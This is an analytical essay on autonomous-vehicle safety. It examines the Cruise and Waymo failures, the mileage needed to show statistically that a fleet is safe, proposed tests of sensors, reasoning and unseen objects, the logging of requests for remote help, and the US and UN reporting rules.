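In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and then dragged her. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and Teoh and colleagues list the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a company's programme.

Cruise explained the dragging in a recall the following month. The car had detected the impact and stopped, but the software misclassified it as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it started moving again and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

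The Level 4 fallback itself caused harm here. The car pulled over, which is normally the safe thing to do after a minor collision. A sensor that covered the space under the car might have prevented the harm, as might a simple rule to stay put after hitting a person, provided the software kept track of having hit one.

### Which failures more sensors would have prevented

Extra sensors would probably have made little difference in most of the Waymo cases with a known cause. The cars already had cameras, lidar and radar, and they detected the bus and the water. Extra sensors might have helped with the missed closure signs if the view was poor, but those closures were planned, so sending the cars that information in advance would have been easier.

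This doesn't show that lidar and radar are unnecessary. The crashes they prevent don't appear in recall filings, so a fleet with good sensors will mostly have failures of the other two kinds. The poor-visibility crashes of Tesla's camera-only system, which NHTSA is investigating (EA26002), fit this explanation, since radar or lidar could plausibly have prevented some of them.

The list is also a biased sample. It contains failures that led to a recall, a citation or an investigation, and the companies wrote most of the explanations. It can show that a kind of failure happens but not how common it is.

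The Waymo cases support the claim that a car needs more than accurate perception, but they give less support to the claim that it needs general-purpose reasoning. Stopping for deep water and staying behind a school bus are standard rules that learner drivers know. The cars broke them because another goal took priority or because the software had no firm rule to stop. A strict rule that other goals could not override would probably have been enough in both situations. Broad knowledge might have helped in other cases, where a car had to recognise a rolling roadblock or realise that a hidden officer was still directing traffic.

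Waymo's repeated failures are more worrying than any single one. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes again about three months after a fix, and they kept passing stopped school buses after a separate fix. Both situations are common enough that engineers had examples to work from, but fixing the known cases did not make the cars handle similar ones reliably.

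## What evidence would settle the question

Waymo's and Tesla's fleets differ in their sensors, software, maps, operating areas and use of remote staff. If one fleet crashes less, any of these five differences could be the reason. Even if each difference added or removed a fixed number of crashes, separating their effects would take at least six fleets with different combinations of these features.

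If a camera-only fleet drove as safely as Waymo's in similar places and conditions, that would show that a car does not need lidar there. It would not show whether the car needs general-purpose reasoning, because the fleet's software might include it. A bad safety record would be harder to interpret, since the cameras might have missed something or the software might have misread good images.

### How many miles proof takes

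Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The chance of no events in n miles drops to 5% when the true rate r satisfies rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would be less than 5% likely. So if no events occur in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

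In 2025 there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the required distance to about 303 million miles.

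Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the first figure, but that figure applies only if nobody died in any crash involving its cars, including crashes other people caused. One death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles, and two to about 570 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and rural highways.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, which Kalra and Paddock wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2016. They calculated how far a fleet must drive without failure to show that it is no worse than people, and how far it must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%. They also calculated how far a fleet that is 20% better than people must drive to have an 80% chance of proving that it is better.

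| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | No worse, with no failures | Rate known to within 20% | Proof of a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, since (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96, and cars with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone. In their example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo's fleet drives about ten times as far each week, but would still need more than 50 years.

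It is easier to prove that a fleet is safer than people if it is much safer. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, there would be about an 87% chance of proving that it is better within 570 million miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027.

### What injuries and minor crashes leave out

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can measure the injury rate over about a seventieth of the distance needed for the death rate. If a company updates its software every month and its fleet drives four million miles a week, each version covers about 17 million miles, which is enough to detect a large change in the injury rate but far too little to measure the death rate.

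A fleet's injury rate may not reveal a deadly flaw, because injuries and deaths can have different causes. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers, or about 15 injuries and 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose it also has a flaw that makes the cars miss stationary lorries in low sun, which kills one more person every 100 million miles. Deaths would rise to 1.22, above the human rate, while injuries would stay at about 15.

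Minor crashes are also harder to count. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so the human benchmark is uncertain. A fleet that reports every minor crash could look worse than human drivers who report few of theirs.

An average can also mask performance in the disputed conditions. If cars drive 1% of their miles in low sun, a fleet needs 390 million miles to collect 3.9 million in low sun. Elluswamy calls evaluation the most difficult problem in self-driving, because a fleet can drive safely for a year and then have one incident that stops the programme. Experiments that change one part of a system at a time would give quicker and clearer answers than waiting for crashes.

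### Hiding lidar and radar

For the first test, a company with a multi-sensor fleet would train two versions of its driving system on the same recordings, one with all the sensors and one with cameras alone. The camera-only version would need its own training because a network that has learned to rely on lidar may drive badly with the lidar switched off, however good the cameras are.

The camera-only version would then run in the company's cars without controlling them. Engineers would count how often it missed a danger that the full system detected, or badly misjudged its position, and sort these errors by distance, light and weather. Both versions would also drive in a closed-loop simulator to show which errors lead to collisions.

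Dangerous misses should be much more common than crashes. If cameras missed a danger once in 50,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would record 80 misses a week. If they missed one every 100 million miles, the fleet would record about one miss every six months. Either way, the company would soon know roughly what the limit of camera-only driving is. The count would leave out anything that all the sensors missed.

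If the camera-only version missed almost no dangers, even in glare and darkness, the case for lidar and radar would be very weak, though a car might still need maps, checks and remote help. If it kept missing dangers however much training data it had, neither camera-only position could be right for that domain. The case for general-purpose reasoning would be weaker if the full system made hardly any serious mistakes without a reasoning component, because the camera-only version's mistakes would then come from a lack of sensor data.

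Waymo seems to have done at least part of this test, since Thirumalai said that its models see far better with all three sensors, but it has not published the figures. Researchers have run smaller versions:

- *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) removed sensors in turn from a racing car's tracking system, using a 315-second recording of a high-speed chase. Errors in the other car's position rose clearly without lidar, but cameras helped track it beyond lidar's range.
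- *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) corrupted the sensor data in a closed-loop simulator. A system that always gave cameras and lidar equal weight drove worse than systems with only one of them. The best driver combined both more carefully.
- *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) added learned lidar features to a planner that already used lidar to choose which parts of the camera images to process. The average path error rose from 0.520 to 0.569 metres, although the larger model had 24% more parameters.

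These results suggest that lidar helps most with measuring where things are, and that adding it carelessly can make driving worse. None of the three studies measured how often cameras miss a danger on ordinary roads.

### Removing the reasoning

A fair test of reasoning needs four versions of one model, all the same size and trained on the same driving recordings. Two would start from a network trained on text and images from outside driving. The other two would start from a network given extra training on the driving recordings, using the same amount of computation. In each pair, one version would write out its reasoning before choosing a path, and the other would write the same number of meaningless tokens. The meaningless tokens are a control, because producing any extra tokens gives a network more computation.

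The measure would be the share of closed-loop scenes each version handles properly. Reviewers would first sort the scenes into ordinary ones and ones that require knowledge from outside driving, such as a scene with a handwritten detour sign. It takes about 290 scenes per version to reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 70% one, or somewhat fewer if every version drives the same scenes.

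The case for general-purpose reasoning would fail if neither broad training nor written reasoning helped in scenes that require outside knowledge. If broad training helped but written reasoning did not, only the case for written reasoning would fail. Tesla's position would be much weaker if the broadly trained versions did better in those scenes and the gap did not shrink as all four versions received more driving data. If versions that detected objects equally well differed greatly in how well they drove, better perception alone could not be enough.

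The test could also weaken part of the case for extra safeguards. Engineers could run a separate path check alongside each version and count the dangerous paths the check would have blocked. If the best version produced almost none, the check would add little.

Nvidia came closest to providing this evidence when it compared small models trained with and without reasoning. But both versions had the same broad training, so the comparison could not show whether that training helped. Nvidia also did not choose its simulated scenes to require outside knowledge.

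### Objects the developers have never seen

In the third test, an independent laboratory would put cars through scenes on a closed course without telling the developers what to expect. The developers would hand over a fixed version of their software beforehand. The laboratory would retire each scene after using it, because the developers would otherwise train on it.

Some scenes should come in pairs that look alike but call for different responses. A worker might hold a stop sign up to traffic in one scene and carry it under an arm in the other. The course should also include harmless objects, so that a car can't do well by braking for everything. Ordinary drivers could go through the same scenes to provide a human benchmark.

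The laboratory would record how far away each car first responded, whether it responded correctly, and how often it braked needlessly. By the rule of three, a car that passes 60 trials without a failure has a failure rate below about 5%, and one that passes 300 has a rate below about 1%. A few hundred trials are enough to find common weaknesses but far too few to prove that a car is safe.

If camera-only cars often missed objects that cars with lidar detected, that would count against both camera-only positions. If cars detected the objects but often responded wrongly, that would show that better perception is not enough. The case for general-purpose reasoning could be refuted if a network trained only on driving video matched language-trained systems in scenes that depend on meaning. Much worse performance by that network would undermine Tesla's position. The case for extra sensors and maps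 would be weaker if camera-only cars without maps did as well as Waymo's, including in poor light.

CODA and DriveOSS provide part of this evidence by testing whether software can find unusual objects. But developers can study both collections in advance, and neither tests how a car drives.

### Publishing every request for help

The fourth test needs no new technology. Each company would publish a log of every request its cars make for human help, along with the miles they drive. For each request, the log would give the software version, the driving conditions, the reason for the request, how long the car waited and what the remote person did. It would distinguish cases where the person advised the car from cases where the person moved it.

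Independent reviewers would sort the cars' requests for human help by what the car lacked, such as a clear view, knowledge of what something meant, or just permission to proceed, and count each kind per 1,000 miles. A company could lower that number by making its cars drive less cautiously, so the log would also have to include crashes, traffic violations and long stops. To find out how many requests need a person, the company could also delay its answers to a random sample of cars that had stopped somewhere safe.

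If most requests for remote help came from scenes the car had described correctly, better perception would not remove the need for help. Tesla's position would look weak if requests about new kinds of scene stopped becoming rarer while the driving data kept growing. The log would count against general-purpose reasoning if adding a reasoning model did not reduce requests about what a scene meant. If requests fell almost to zero without more crashes or stalled cars, that would count against the need for remote help.

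No company has published such a log, and all seven that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to give even a rate. His office reports that several companies often design their cars to stop somewhere safe if the cars can't reach a remote person in time. Each company should therefore also be able to count those stops.

### What regulators require companies to disclose

American rules concentrate on crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies have five days to report a driverless crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. They report some less serious crashes monthly, but since June 2025 they no longer have to report the most minor ones.

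Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objects that companies may keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash in each crash report. These details matter most for this dispute because without them, outsiders often can't tell whether a car failed to see something or misunderstood it, or whether a later update fixed the fault.

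The duty to report also begins only when a company learns of a crash. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system two weeks later, from a social media post. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars remotely to be required to find and report such incidents. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he would soon introduce a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance.

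In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also record safety data in the car and keep monitoring performance after launch. The main requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a very similar standard.

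The UN rules do not favor a particular approach to cameras or reasoning. The January draft set no numerical performance requirements and mandated no particular technology, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies can therefore try different designs, but two regulators could judge the same evidence differently. The draft lets authorities demand extra tests, so they could ask for trials with undisclosed objects or for results with the lidar data withheld. It also requires companies to report safety incidents to the authorities, though this does not by itself make the reports public.

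The rules do not automatically change American law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations. China plans more detailed national rules based on them, according to *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN group's next topics include end-to-end systems and safety performance indicators. Those indicators could include dangerous misses and requests for help per mile.

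### What each position predicts

| Evidence | Better camera perception is enough | One network trained on driving video learns enough | The car needs general-purpose reasoning | The car needs extra sensors, maps, checks and remote help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar hidden | Few extra dangerous misses | Few extra misses, and fewer as data grows | Serious mistakes remain even with every sensor | Many extra misses, especially in glare, fog and darkness |
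| Reasoning removed | Little change | Little change, given enough driving data | Much worse driving where outside knowledge matters | Dangerous paths for a separate check to block, with or without reasoning |
| Secret objects | Cars that detect an object respond correctly | Good responses without language training | Language-trained cars do better where meaning matters | Cars with several sensors detect more objects, and sooner |
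| Requests for help | Fall as detection improves | Fall as driving data grows | Fall mainly as reasoning improves | Become rarer but do not disappear |
| A safe camera-only fleet in a wide domain | Expected | Expected | Possible, if its software can reason | Not expected |
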